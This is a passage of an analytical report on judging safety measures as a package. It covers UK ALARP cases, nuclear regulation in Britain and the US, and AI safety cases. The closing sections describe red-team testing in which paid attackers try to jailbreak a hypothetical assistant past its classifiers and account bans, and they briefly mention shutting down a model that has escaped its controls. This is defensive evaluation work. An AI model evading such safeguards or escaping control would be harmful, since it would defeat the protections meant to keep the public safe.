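Removing the risk completely is therefore worth £9,283. Because the consequences would be so severe, HSE allows a disproportion factor of up to about 10, so the company might have to spend as much as £93,000.

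Suppose the explosion could start in ten ways, each with a chance of one in a million a year, and an analyst assesses each cause separately, which HSE does not do. Preventing one cause is worth £928. Because each cause looks like a low risk to the public, the analyst applies Locke's factor of two and concludes that spending up to £1,857 on it is justified. The ten amounts add up to about £18,600, a fifth of the earlier figure, although the plant is exactly as dangerous as before. A £60,000 system that prevented all ten causes would be justified under the earlier calculation but not under this one.

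The analyst wrongly chooses the factor from the size of each slice. People living near the plant face all ten causes at once, so every slice should get the factor that suits the whole risk. The ten amounts then add up to £93,000 again. HSE's instruction to look at the full picture guards against this error, but only if the person working on one cause knows about the other nine.

Slicing also provides an exception to the earlier proof that measures with additive or overlapping benefits can't pass together if each fails alone. The proof holds when the disproportion factor is constant, because every benefit is multiplied by the same number, but it can fail when the factor grows with the amount of risk under review. Suppose ten measures each remove one cause and cost £5,000, share no costs and don't depend on each other. Each fails when reviewed alone, because the limit is £1,857, but they pass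 when reviewed together, because they cost £50,000 and the limit is £93,000.

An economist might reply that spending £50,000 to avoid £9,283 of harm was never worthwhile, and that slicing happened to prevent it. Whether the refusal is a mistake therefore depends on the reasons for the higher factor. HSE's reasons are that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that each kill one, and that the estimates are imprecise in ways that matter more when the risk is high. Both reasons apply to catastrophic harm from AI, but neither determines how large the factor should be.

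### When every part is ALARP

Menon and colleagues examined real safety cases from several industries. They repeatedly found that the writers had shown that the risk from each hazard was ALARP and concluded that the risk from the whole system was too. The writers typically gave no reason to believe that this followed.

It often doesn't. The list of hazards may be incomplete, or the writer may count the same risk twice because two hazards are linked. Several hazards may share the cost of one tool, as with the logging system described earlier. They may also depend on one limited resource, such as an operator's attention. Each analysis may assume that the operator will respond in time, which is correct as long as nothing else is going wrong. But if one fault sets off every alarm, the operator can't attend to them all. A team that reviews alerts from an AI system could be overwhelmed in the same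 way.

Precautions can also create risks. HSE gives the example of scaffold fans, platforms that stick out from a building site to protect passers-by from falling objects. Somebody has to climb up to fit them. HSE tells the builder to control that danger as a separate hazard, but to leave the fans out if fitting them would be more dangerous than the falling objects.

Menon and colleagues describe a harder case in which one group is responsible for a military system's safety in training and another for its safety in operations. More realistic training, such as training at night, makes operations safer but training more dangerous. If both groups answer for the total risk, they can agree to train at night. If each has to show that its own part is ALARP, the training group has good reason to stay in daylight, because that reduces the only risk it answers for. Both groups could then pass their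 reviews while more people die overall.

Menon and colleagues propose comparing complete designs. Let R be the risk that a design leaves and C its cost. A design p isn't ALARP if some other design q leaves less risk and either costs less or satisfies

(Rp − Rq) / (Cq − Cp) > f

The left side is the risk removed per extra pound. The constant f is the least risk an extra pound must remove before the law requires the company to spend it. If risk is expressed in pounds and the disproportion factor is 10, f is 0.1. Menon and colleagues reverse the order of the costs, which makes their constant negative, but the test is the same.

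In the earlier example of the attacker with two routes, a company that looks one measure ahead will do nothing. Closing both routes would remove 100 units of risk at a cost of 60, or 1.67 units of risk for each unit spent. That is far above 0.1, so doing nothing isn't ALARP.

However, a design fails under this formula if a safer one is available at a reasonable price, but never for having unnecessary measures. If the company adds an expensive measure that achieves nothing, the design still passes because no other design is safer. ALARP is a minimum duty, so a company that wants to remove weak measures has to look for them itself. HSE lets companies relax their controls when circumstances change, as long as the risk remains ALARP, although its withdrawn note told inspectors to expect this only in exceptional cases.

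### Combined options at four power stations

*ALARPing risk reduction measures* (Davy, Turner and Craig, 2019) describes how the energy company EDF faced these problems in reviews at four of its British nuclear power stations. The reviews dealt with spills of fuel oil and water-treatment chemicals into the sea, not radiation or harm to people. At each station, a team listed dozens of possible improvements and estimated the most that would be worth spending on each, including the disproportion factor. The team then compared combinations of the best ones.

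At the second station, two of the 56 ideas dealt with leaks from the same stretch of pipe. A double-walled pipe would cost £25,000 and, on its own, would justify spending £389,000. A containment barrier around the pipe would cost £10,000 and, on its own, would justify spending £428,000. Two managers judging them separately would have approved both. But once either was in place, the other would justify spending less than £5,000, so the team chose only the barrier.

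That choice also affected measures that had nothing to do with the pipe. A dedicated delivery vehicle would cost £50,000, and at first the team could justify spending up to £61,000 on it. After the team chose the barrier and one improvement to the fuel system, the station's total risk was lower, so the disproportion factors fell. The vehicle would still have prevented as many spills, but the team could now justify spending only £41,000 on it and dropped it. When the factor depends on the total risk, even measures against unrelated accidents can affect each other's approval.

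How a team judges a combination of options matters a lot, as the fourth station shows. Options 2 and 3 both reduced spills from the same fuel system, and option 47 dealt with a different chemical.

| Options adopted | Cost | Most the benefit would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 47 | £85,000 | £265,000 |
| 3 and 47 | £40,000 | £71,000 |
| 2, 3 and 47 | £105,000 | £266,000 |

All three combinations pass comfortably as a whole. The last leaves slightly less risk than the others, so an operator that compared only totals could read HSE's rule as requiring it. But option 3 costs £20,000 and adds less than £2,000 of benefit to the other two. Davy and colleagues rejected it for that reason, even though the three options together passed.

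The team still judged each idea separately as a first filter, dropping any that cost far more than its own benefit would justify. Davy and colleagues argue that this is safe because adopting one measure can only make the others less effective. That is reasonable for barriers against the same spill, but wrong for two measures that need each other or share a large cost. A developer that copied the procedure would have to look for such pairs before filtering. The study also can't show that the chosen combinations prevented any spills, since it compares estimates made before the work began.

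### A fixed limit

A regulator could instead set a numerical limit on the total risk, like the criterion in the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues. People would then have to consider all the safeguards together, because no single measure determines whether the limit is met. Slicing would also be pointless, since the slices have to add up to the same total.

However, a limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk below it. If the limit is 10 and the residual risk is 8, a measure that would cut the risk to 3 and costs almost nothing is optional under the limit, but ALARP requires it. If the residual risk is 12 and every further measure would be far too expensive, the company has met its ALARP duty but still exceeds the limit. ONR therefore uses both tests. It expects new plants to meet its upper levels as a minimum, and then asks what more the operator could reasonably do.

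Pass-or-fail limits give developers certainty. *Too Close To Home* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, makes this point about a British rule on how many people may live near a new reactor, although the industry dislikes the rule. Officials draw rings around the site at one-kilometre intervals out to 30 kilometres and divide them into twelve segments. They give more weight to people who live closer because those people would receive a larger dose of radiation in an accident. The weighted population must stay under one benchmark in every segment and under another across the full circle out to each distance. Officials still had to decide which totals to limit. Because they limited each segment as well as the full circle, one crowded segment could rule out a site with few people around it on average.

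The United States may soon rely more on dose limits. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping a 50-year-old duty on companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already within the limits. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, who thought the duty was a fair idea but said that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter measures, and that people disagreed about what was reasonable.

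British ministers have a similar complaint. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) told the prime minister that nuclear regulators often make costly decisions out of proportion to the risk, and that the government should set the national standard for tolerable risk itself. The government accepted his recommendations in principle. *Building our nuclear nation* (UK government, 2026) criticised ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources. The government believes that this target leads to upgrades with no health benefit. Comparing the doses can't show that any particular upgrade was wasteful, because that also depends on its cost, but it does suggest how individually defensible improvements could continue long after the total risk had become very small.

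The government also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, and hoped to finish by the end of 2026. According to Wangmo, some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September. ONR is also rewriting the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. It expected to publish the final version in December 2026.

### Judging disproportion without reliable numbers

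One objection to using ALARP for AI is that the test weighs costs against risks, and nobody knows the risks of a new technology. The explosion example works because engineers have long records of how often valves and pipes fail. AI developers have no such records for the disasters they most want to prevent, and they have little established good practice to follow.

Regulators reply that ALARP rests mainly on reasoned argument. ONR doesn't expect a cost-benefit analysis in most cases and won't accept one as the whole argument. A company can still list the further measures it could take and explain why it rejected each one, and an inspector can often tell a good reason from an excuse without a calculation. For example, if a measure would take an engineer one afternoon, not having got round to it is an inadequate reason at any plausible level of risk.

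When a company does rely on numbers to refuse a safety measure, HSE counts their uncertainty against the company. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost slightly above the limit isn't a convincing reason to refuse. In the explosion example, a refusal would be convincing only if the measure cost more than about £280,000, rather than £93,000. In a note it has since withdrawn, HSE went further and expected companies to adopt any measure that seemed reasonable on its face when the uncertainty was large or the worst case could kill many people.

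That protects the public from a company that uses uncertainty as an excuse not to act, but it makes the test less able to rule out measures. Suppose the yearly chance of the explosion is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. With a factor of 10, the most the company should spend is somewhere between £9,300 and £930,000, so the test can't determine whether it should buy a £50,000 measure. Few people could give even that narrow a range for the chance that a future AI model will help someone release a biological weapon. If every speculative safeguard gets the benefit of the doubt separately, a developer could end up with dozens of them. A fixed limit wouldn't avoid the problem, because the developer would still have to estimate the total risk to know whether it was under the limit.

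Some choices need less information. Davy and colleagues had no agreed way to put a price on damage to the sea, so they repeated their analysis with different values. At the third station, multiplying the values by five brought four more options into consideration but didn't change the conclusion that one measure would be enough. The higher values raised every option's benefit in the same proportion, so the order of preference stayed the same. Similarly, a developer choosing between two sets of misuse safeguards with the same cost can pick the one that stops more attacks without knowing how many attacks to expect. This doesn't help it choose between a misuse classifier and better protection of the model's weights, because that choice depends on whether misuse or theft is the greater danger.

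A company can also pay for research into a risk. Menon and colleagues point out that such research may show that the first estimate was much too high or too low, though it doesn't change the risk itself. They suggest weighing the cost of the research against the cost of further precautions, but engineers haven't agreed whether to base an ALARP argument on the expected risk or the worst plausible one. A developer that can't tell whether its next safeguard is worth the money may do better to spend it on testing the safeguards it already has.

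## The American rule against hiding weak measures in a bundle

ALARP doesn't stop anyone from adding safety measures that achieve little. Nuclear companies in the United States complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could add such measures to its rules because it usually compared costs and benefits for a whole rule at once. A requirement with a large net benefit could then make up for another that wasn't worth its cost. The NRC accepted that this could happen, and in May 2004 it issued criteria for deciding which requirements belong in a rule.

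### How one requirement pays for another

Suppose a new rule drops an outdated test, which saves plants 50 and does no harm, and adds an inspection that costs 20 and prevents 5 of harm. The rule as a whole passes because it has a net benefit of 35, but without the inspection the net benefit would be 50. A plant owner who wants the saving has to accept the inspection too.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traces the issue to a plan from 2000 for a new rule on combustible gas in reactors. Plants could choose between the old rule and the new one, but they couldn't pick individual parts of the new one. Because the choice was voluntary, the usual protections against new requirements didn't apply. The agency's commissioners agreed to this in January 2001, but told their staff that any new requirement should still be justifiable on some cost-benefit basis.

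Later that year they gave more specific instructions for a rule on whether plant workers are fit for duty. The staff was to analyse the rule as a whole, then look separately at any change whose costs seemed out of proportion to its safety benefit. This approach takes little effort because most requirements never need a separate analysis, but it relies on somebody noticing the ones that do.

The backfit rule is the usual protection for a licensed plant. A backfit is a new or changed requirement that the NRC imposes on plants it has already licensed. The NRC normally has to show that the backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that the increase justifies the cost. The rule has no multiplier like the British disproportion factor. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, analysts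 must also consider whether the backfit would make the plant more complicated to run, and how it relates to other existing and proposed requirements. The NRC doesn't weigh costs when it decides that a plant needs a measure for "adequate protection", the basic level of safety that every plant must provide.

### Necessary, related and unrelated requirements

Under the 2004 criteria, an analyst first asks whether a particular requirement is necessary for the rule to achieve its stated objective. If it is, the requirement stays. Decision-makers are choosing between the whole rule and no rule, so judging that requirement separately can't help them. The analyst should still estimate its cost where practical, because the total cost has to include it.

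Other requirements support the objective but are not necessary to it. The NRC should include one of these only if it makes the package "more cost-beneficial". The analyst checks this by comparing the whole rule's costs and benefits with and without the requirement, using numbers, a written judgement or both.

"More cost-beneficial" could mean a higher ratio of benefits to costs or a larger difference between them, and a change can improve one while worsening the other. Suppose a rule costs 10 and brings benefits of 100, and an extra requirement would cost 10 and bring another 30. Adding it lowers the ratio from 10 to 6.5 but raises the net benefit from 90 to 110. The NRC explained that it meant the net benefit, so this requirement would go in.

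The NRC also sometimes combines unrelated requirements in one rule to avoid the expense of writing several, and the criteria allow this if it makes the whole rule more cost-beneficial. But if an unrelated requirement is a backfit, the NRC must justify it separately and leave it out of the analysis of the rest of the rule.

Under the backfit test, therefore, each related requirement must be worth its own cost, but only the initiative as a whole must produce a "substantial increase" in safety. If each requirement had to produce a substantial increase by itself, the NRC would be applying a materiality threshold, with the faults described earlier.

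NRC staff judge whether an increase in safety is substantial partly by how much it lowers core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. The NRC's *Special Circumstances and Relationship to Other Procedural Requirements*, a draft appendix to the guidelines, advises staff generally to stop work on a proposal that lowers this frequency by less than 10 in a million, unless they can justify it in another way. Suppose five related requirements would each lower it by 3 in a million, and their effects add up. Together they would lower it by 15 in a million, so they could go forward as one initiative, provided that each is worth its cost. Five unrelated requirements with the same individual effects would probably all fail.

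### What the industry asked for

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, wanted a stricter rule for voluntary alternatives like the one on combustible gas, with each requirement in them both necessary and cost-justified. The NRC replied that this would exclude any change that wasn't necessary to a rule's purpose, including improvements, however large their benefits relative to their cost, and relaxations that saved money.

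The institute had a more sympathetic case against necessary requirements that cost too much, since it could reasonably ask why a company should pay for something that isn't worth the money. But a necessary requirement can look worthless by itself because its benefit depends on the others. In the earlier example of an attacker with two routes, closing only one achieves nothing, so both closures would fail if tested separately. The NRC's approach still counts the cost of a necessary requirement, but compares it with what the whole rule achieves.

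The institute also objected that analysts had too much freedom to decide which requirements to group together. It wanted the NRC to give outsiders enough information to check those decisions. The NRC answered that managers, advisory committees and the public would review them, and that analysts would explain in each analysis why they had split a rule. Yet the final criteria generally don't require analysts to document how they decided on the level of detail. The public can challenge the grouping, but this may be difficult without a written record of the reasons for it.

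The law firm Ballard Spahr Andrews & Ingersoll submitted the other comments on behalf of a group of reactor owners. The group called the criteria a positive step but wanted the NRC to make separate analysis the default and justify any exception. The NRC refused to make this a general requirement because each optional requirement might consist of many smaller steps, and testing every step could take a great many comparisons. In its view, analysts should split a rule further only when doing so produces substantially different options that could affect the result, and they can usually ignore small, uncontroversial parts.

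The owners' group did agree with the NRC about unrelated backfits. It also prompted the clearest statement of which part of the backfit test applies to a single requirement and which to the whole initiative.

### Rules with too many parts to test

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes codes for building, inspecting and testing plant equipment, and the NRC regularly adopts new editions. One edition can contain hundreds or even thousands of provisions, too many to test separately, so the 2004 criteria usually let analysts estimate the effects of the edition's main features and add them up without examining each provision.

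The NRC's main reason for the exemption is that other people have already done much of the work of assessing the measures. Engineers, plant owners and regulators all help write the codes, which tend to be uncontroversial. Companies also know when they receive a licence that they must update their inspection and testing programmes every ten years. The exemption resembles the British use of good practice, since both regulators rely on people who have already considered whether the measures are reasonable.

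The owners' group wanted the NRC to screen out individual provisions that weren't worth their cost, an approach the commissioners had already rejected. One concern was that the society's volunteers would lose interest if their work might never affect operating plants. Another was that some states apply the latest codes to other industries, so a nuclear plant could follow an older code than a conventional plant does. The chairman at the time acknowledged that the society didn't analyse its revisions as rigorously as the backfit rule requires, but said it weighed costs and benefits implicitly. Implicit weighing is weaker evidence than a cost-benefit test, and an AI developer adopting a long list of recommended controls should check that the list's writers considered costs at all.

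The exemption doesn't apply if a new edition takes a substantially different direction from the existing requirements. The NRC then treats the change as a backfit, as it did in 1996 when it first required operating plants to inspect their containments under these codes. It also applies the backfit rule when it wants plants to adopt a code provision sooner than the normal timetable requires.

The White House budget office gave other agencies similar advice in *Circular A-4*, its 2003 guide to analysing regulations. It said individual provisions need examining, but accepted that analysts can't test every combination when many provisions interact widely. They should use judgement to select the most important ones, list all the alternatives they considered and show which they chose for the main analysis. The NRC described its own criteria as consistent with the circular, but such a list would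 answer much of the Nuclear Energy Institute's complaint about undocumented judgement. The budget office revised the circular in 2023 and later withdrew the revision, as Robinson indicates in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The NRC's 2026 analyses cite the 2003 version.

### Running the test

The with-and-without test gives the right answer in the example of the attacker with two routes. Closing both routes has a net benefit of 40. If the analyst removes either closure, the other still costs 30 but achieves nothing, so the net benefit falls to −30 and both closures stay. They would also stay under the first step of the criteria, because the rule can't stop the attacker without both.

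The test also removes surplus measures. In the example of the three filters that each stop 30% of the harm, dropping one raises the net benefit from −9.3 to 1, and dropping a second raises it to 5. The last filter stays because removing it would lower the net benefit to zero.

As with the three strong layers described earlier, the analyst must update the package after each removal, or all three filters would be removed. The 2004 criteria mention "iterative" comparisons, but contain no instruction to take each decision into account before making the next.

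Analysts must also measure a requirement's benefit with the rest of the package in place. A second filter can pass a cost-benefit test by itself but not be worth adding to the first. In its 2003 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reasoned that including a cost-justified requirement would clearly increase a rule's net benefit, which isn't true if the analyst judged the requirement alone. The NRC's later definition avoids this error by comparing the net benefit with and without the requirement.

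Splitting a package too finely can protect a weak group of measures. Suppose a package contains a classifier with a net benefit of 50 and two measures that each close one route to a separate harm of 100. Each closure costs 60, and neither achieves anything without the other. The full package has a net benefit of 30. Removing one closure lowers this to −10, so each closure passes the test. But removing both raises it to 50. Together the closures cost 20 more than they are worth, and the classifier's benefit hides that loss, as the industry feared. To see this, the analyst has to treat the pair as one requirement. Ten measures form 45 possible pairs, but only pairs that depend on each other need this treatment.

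A regulator can avoid the test by calling a requirement necessary to the rule's objective. Under the criteria, that objective comes from the rule's preamble, which the NRC itself writes. If the objective is to reduce deaths from reactor accidents, analysts can ask whether more training helps enough to justify its cost. But if the objective is to improve equipment, procedures and training, then training is necessary by definition. An AI developer could do the same by making its objective "several layers of protection" instead of a given level of risk.

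Finally, the test is hard to apply when nobody can put a value on the benefits. The commissioners had asked for extra care with the fitness-for-duty rule in 2001, and it became final in 2008. The NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* puts the rule's net cost at $445 million to $694 million, because analysts lacked the information and models to express its safety benefits in dollars. The NRC relied on a written judgement that these benefits justified the cost. It did the same for a 2009 rule on plant security, which had a net cost of $590 million to $857 million. Such judgements may be sound, but they make it hard to tell whether removing one requirement would have improved the rule.

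### After Fukushima

The NRC's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident shows why it can matter a great deal whether decision-makers may judge the parts of a package separately. In 2012 the agency ordered American plants to prepare for events more extreme than their designers had planned for. It considered the main order necessary for adequate protection, so cost wasn't an obstacle. The staff then drafted a permanent rule. Most of the rule's requirements came from that order, according to an NRC staff paper, but the staff added others.

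One draft would have required plants to maintain severe accident management guidelines, which tell operators what to do after a reactor core starts to melt. Plants already had these guidelines voluntarily. The staff called them "an essential part of the regulatory framework" for dealing with accidents, as the Union of Concerned Scientists reported in *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans*. But in August 2015 the commissioners told the staff to remove the requirement. In *Chairman Burns Comments on SECY-15-0065*, the agency's chairman, Burns, praised the staff's work and approved publication of the draft only if the requirement was removed. If the commissioners had had to accept or reject the whole draft, the guidelines might well have become compulsory, because rejecting them would have meant rejecting everything else in it.

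After public comment, the NRC also dropped a proposed requirement that plants have equipment and methods for estimating radiation doses when several sources release radioactive material at once. A commenter pointed out that companies were already doing this voluntarily, and asked for a documented analysis showing that the requirement would substantially increase safety at a justified cost. The NRC conceded in its *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* that it had not sufficiently justified the requirement. The commenter had asked for more than the 2004 criteria require, because they apply the "substantial increase" test to the whole initiative when its parts are related.

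The staff's later draft still went well beyond the original orders. It would have required plants to account for new estimates of earthquake and flood risks, combine their emergency procedures into one response, and hold drills or exercises. In January 2019 a divided Commission rejected large parts of the draft. Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), a law firm's account, describes the majority's reasons as placing renewed emphasis on backfit analysis. The final rule appeared that August.

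Separating the requirements changed the outcome of these decisions, but not necessarily for the better. Guidelines for a melting core matter only after many other safeguards have failed, so they will appear to be worth very little in a with-and-without test if the analyst thinks such a failure is extremely unlikely. If the true chance is ten times higher, perhaps because one flood can disable several safeguards together, the guidelines are worth ten times as much. Last-resort measures for AI systems, such as plans for shutting down a model that has escaped its controls, could be undervalued for the same reason.

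Their value also depends on what companies would do without a rule. Suppose a requirement costs plants 10 and prevents 40 in harm, and inspections and paperwork cost another 5. If no plant would otherwise take the measure, the net benefit is 25. If nine in ten would take it anyway, the requirement prevents only 4 in harm and costs plants only 1, but inspections and paperwork still cost 5, so the net loss is 2.

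NRC guidance tells analysts to calculate the result twice, once ignoring voluntary measures and once assuming they will continue. If the two results lead to different conclusions, analysts should estimate how likely companies are to continue the measures, for instance by checking for written commitments. People who wanted compulsory severe accident guidelines didn't trust voluntary ones. According to the NRC's *MBDBE comment response summary*, one commenter called it "patently absurd" to leave the guidelines to the plants' owners.

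### The criteria under the 2025 and 2026 reforms

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance. The 2004 criteria were still in use in March 2026, when the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) applied them to new rules for licensing advanced reactors. The agency expected the rules to save itself and the industry about $152 million after costs, in today's money. A saving that large could easily have hidden weak requirements.

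Analysts therefore looked separately at the provisions that added costs. Two programmes accounted for about $14.5 million of the $16.6 million total. The larger one, for radiation protection, mostly continued a practice the NRC already imposed through individual licences, so little of its cost was new. The other, for monitoring the condition of plant components, would cost about $2.7 million. The NRC argued that this monitoring made many of the rule's relaxations possible. It would pay for itself if as little as 2% of the rule's $168 million in gross savings depended on it.

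The NRC also stated that every provision with extra costs was "needed to ensure a complete framework". That is a weaker argument, because an agency can say the same of almost any provision.

A month later, the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the 10 CFR Part 51, Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) gave a more convincing answer. The rule lets companies use a shared environmental study for new reactors instead of analysing every issue themselves. The NRC estimated that preparing to use the study, updating the agency's guidance and reviewing the study after ten years would cost about $368,000 with one applicant. The rule would save that applicant and the NRC about $2.1 million, and the agency expected about 45 applications. The preparation and updates are plainly part of using a shared study, and the savings from one applicant are several times the costs.

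The reforms don't appear to have replaced the criteria or the backfit rule. In September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed more than two dozen rules under the president's order, and none of their titles mentioned the criteria or the backfit rule. A broader rule could still affect them. For example, a proposal issued in July would make it harder for the NRC to demand changes to an approved reactor design during construction.

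That proposal itself bundles 17 separate measures into 553 pages, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. They include licence renewals of up to 40 years instead of 20, more plant changes allowed without prior approval, and emergency planning that varies with a reactor's risk. The NRC plans to finish the rule in early 2027.

Most of the measures relax existing requirements, which reverses the industry's original concern. The savings from 16 good relaxations could hide a 17th that saves 5 but does 8 in harm. The NRC's guidelines require it to show that the public would still have adequate protection and that the savings justify the change, but the bundle could pass both tests even with the bad relaxation in it. Making that relaxation optional wouldn't help, because the company choosing it would get the savings while other people bore much of the risk.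 Comparing the package with and without it would show that the other 16 are better on their own.

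## The safety case as one argument about all safeguards

A safety case is an argument that a whole system is safe enough, so a safeguard belongs in it only as a reason to believe that claim. The writer starts with the claim and works down to test results and other evidence, which lets reviewers see what the developer is relying on each safeguard to do. By contrast, a regulator who tests a rule by removing one requirement at a time treats the requirements as items on a list.

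### From the top claim to the evidence

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) builds a safety case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and each part of that claim needs a definition. A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Hawkins then makes a separate claim about each known hazard (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection) and divides these claims into narrower ones until evidence, such as a test report, can support each one directly.

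After each step, the writer looks for reasons why the argument could be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. The factory may not build the pump exactly as designed, hospital staff may use it in ways the guide doesn't cover, and the list of hazards may be incomplete. In Hawkins's example, the list omits allergic reactions, which earlier pumps caused, so the writer adds a fourth claim. The writer addresses other doubts with better evidence, a design change, or a check that continues once the pump is in use. Some doubts turn out to be mistaken, but Hawkins records them so that reviewers know somebody considered them.

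An AI developer's safeguards appear in both the scope and the argument of such a safety case. Buhl and colleagues put them in the scope, along with the model's training and the rules on who can use it, because the conclusion holds only for that combination. In the argument, the writer has to explain how the safeguards prevent particular harms. Hawkins includes something in the core argument only if it plays a direct part in the chain of events that leads to harm. If a developer has installed twelve safeguards and the argument uses eight, reviewers should ask what the other four are for.

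### An example: safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and runs classifiers on both requests and answers. It checks users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays people to report jailbreaks. It also retrains the assistant and the classifiers every day to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

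The top claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount, T, to the expected harm. Three claims support it, and all of them have to be true:

- The assistant could add that much harm only by helping novices along one particular route. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- With the safeguards in place and the developer following its own procedures, this help adds no more than T.
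- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

Most of the work goes into showing that the safeguards keep the harm below T. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Skilled attackers, paid for success, then try to get the answers by any method a novice could use. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with what the assistant would write without safeguards. Each attacker's results give a curve of how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours.

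This test covers all the safeguards together except account bans. Attackers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for weaknesses, so the testers don't ban anyone. Instead, they tell an attacker when a ban would have happened and add hours to that attacker's recorded time. A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

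The time that bans add to an attack is the number of bans multiplied by the hours needed to replace each account, so classifiers and identity checks make each other more effective. Suppose an attacker loses 5 accounts and needs 8 hours to replace each, which adds 40 hours. Classifiers that doubled the number of bans would raise this to 80 hours, and so would identity checks that doubled the time needed to open an account. Both together would raise it to 160. A manager who added up the gains from two separate proposals would expect 80 more hours, but the real gain is 120. It could be smaller in practice, because attackers would take more care to avoid bans when accounts take longer to replace.

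### From hours of effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues then estimate whether the extra effort would make people give up. They call their method an uplift model, because it compares the expected harm with the assistant to the expected harm if it didn't exist. In either case, the expected harm in a year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of people who try, D is the harm from one success, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant, which the developer compares with T.

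Safeguards affect only p(t). If a person makes Q requests a week, and getting round the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) weeks, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Safeguards make the same progress take longer. Suppose a person needs 200 answers. Getting them takes ten weeks without safeguards, and getting around the safeguards takes another ten. With safeguards, that person has the same chance of success after 20 weeks as they would have had after ten weeks without them.

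A simplified example shows the effect of adding a safeguard. Suppose 100 people a year try to cause the harm, and each one who finishes the work adds 1 to the expected harm. The work takes 40 weeks with no assistant and 10 weeks with an unsafeguarded one, and each safeguard adds 10 weeks. All 100 would spend 10 weeks on it, 50 would spend 20 weeks, 20 would spend 30 weeks, and 10 would spend 40 weeks. The table also includes a population whose patience varies less, in which 90 people would spend 20 weeks and the other numbers are the same.

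| Safeguards | Weeks needed | Harm added (varied patience) | Harm added (similar patience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| One | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Two | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Three | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If people's patience varies, one safeguard avoids 50 and adding a second avoids 30 more. If most people have similar patience, the first avoids only 10, because nearly everyone carries on, but the second avoids 70 more. The attackers' test results are the same in both populations. A safeguard's value therefore depends on the other safeguards and on how soon people give up, and experts have to guess how soon that is. Once the work takes 40 weeks with the assistant, a further safeguard achieves nothing, because people could do the work just as quickly without it.

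The same model can include measures outside the company that lower D or the chance of success, such as protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Halving D halves the remaining harm, but also the value of every safeguard.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false. For example, they assume the same number of people will try however easy the work becomes. They want developers to choose inputs that overstate the risk, but warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The method also works poorly for harms that need only a few requests or could happen within days.

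The claim that the safeguards will stay in place gets much less support. It relies on the developer's promises and on a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. A real developer would probably also need to argue that its model's weights are secure, since a stolen copy would lack these safeguards.

### Why the shape of the argument matters

Reviewers also have to decide how much to trust the argument. Their confidence in a claim is the probability they assign to it being true, which is different from the risk the claim describes.

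If a claim needs five independent supports, and reviewers are 95% confident in each, their confidence in the claim is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If either of two independent supports would be enough, and reviewers are only 80% confident in each, their confidence in the claim is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls supports complementary if the claim depends on all of them and alternative if each can support it independently. Claims about separate hazards are complementary, because the system is safe only if every hazard is under control. Successful tests and a mathematical proof are alternative supports for the claim that software works.

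Confidence in an argument falls quickly as the number of claims that must all hold grows. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. The claim has seven components, including the assumptions that connect the evidence to it. With illustrative confidence levels of 60% to 90% in the components, confidence in the whole claim is about 17%. Raising it to 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in every component, and the claim is only a small part of a full safety case.

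Even 95% confidence may be far too low if the risk acceptance criterion is strict. The sample criterion allows a one in ten million chance of a disaster per year. If reviewers are 95% confident that the system meets it, and the true chance is one in 10,000 when the argument is wrong, the overall chance is about one in 200,000 per year. That is fifty times the criterion, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

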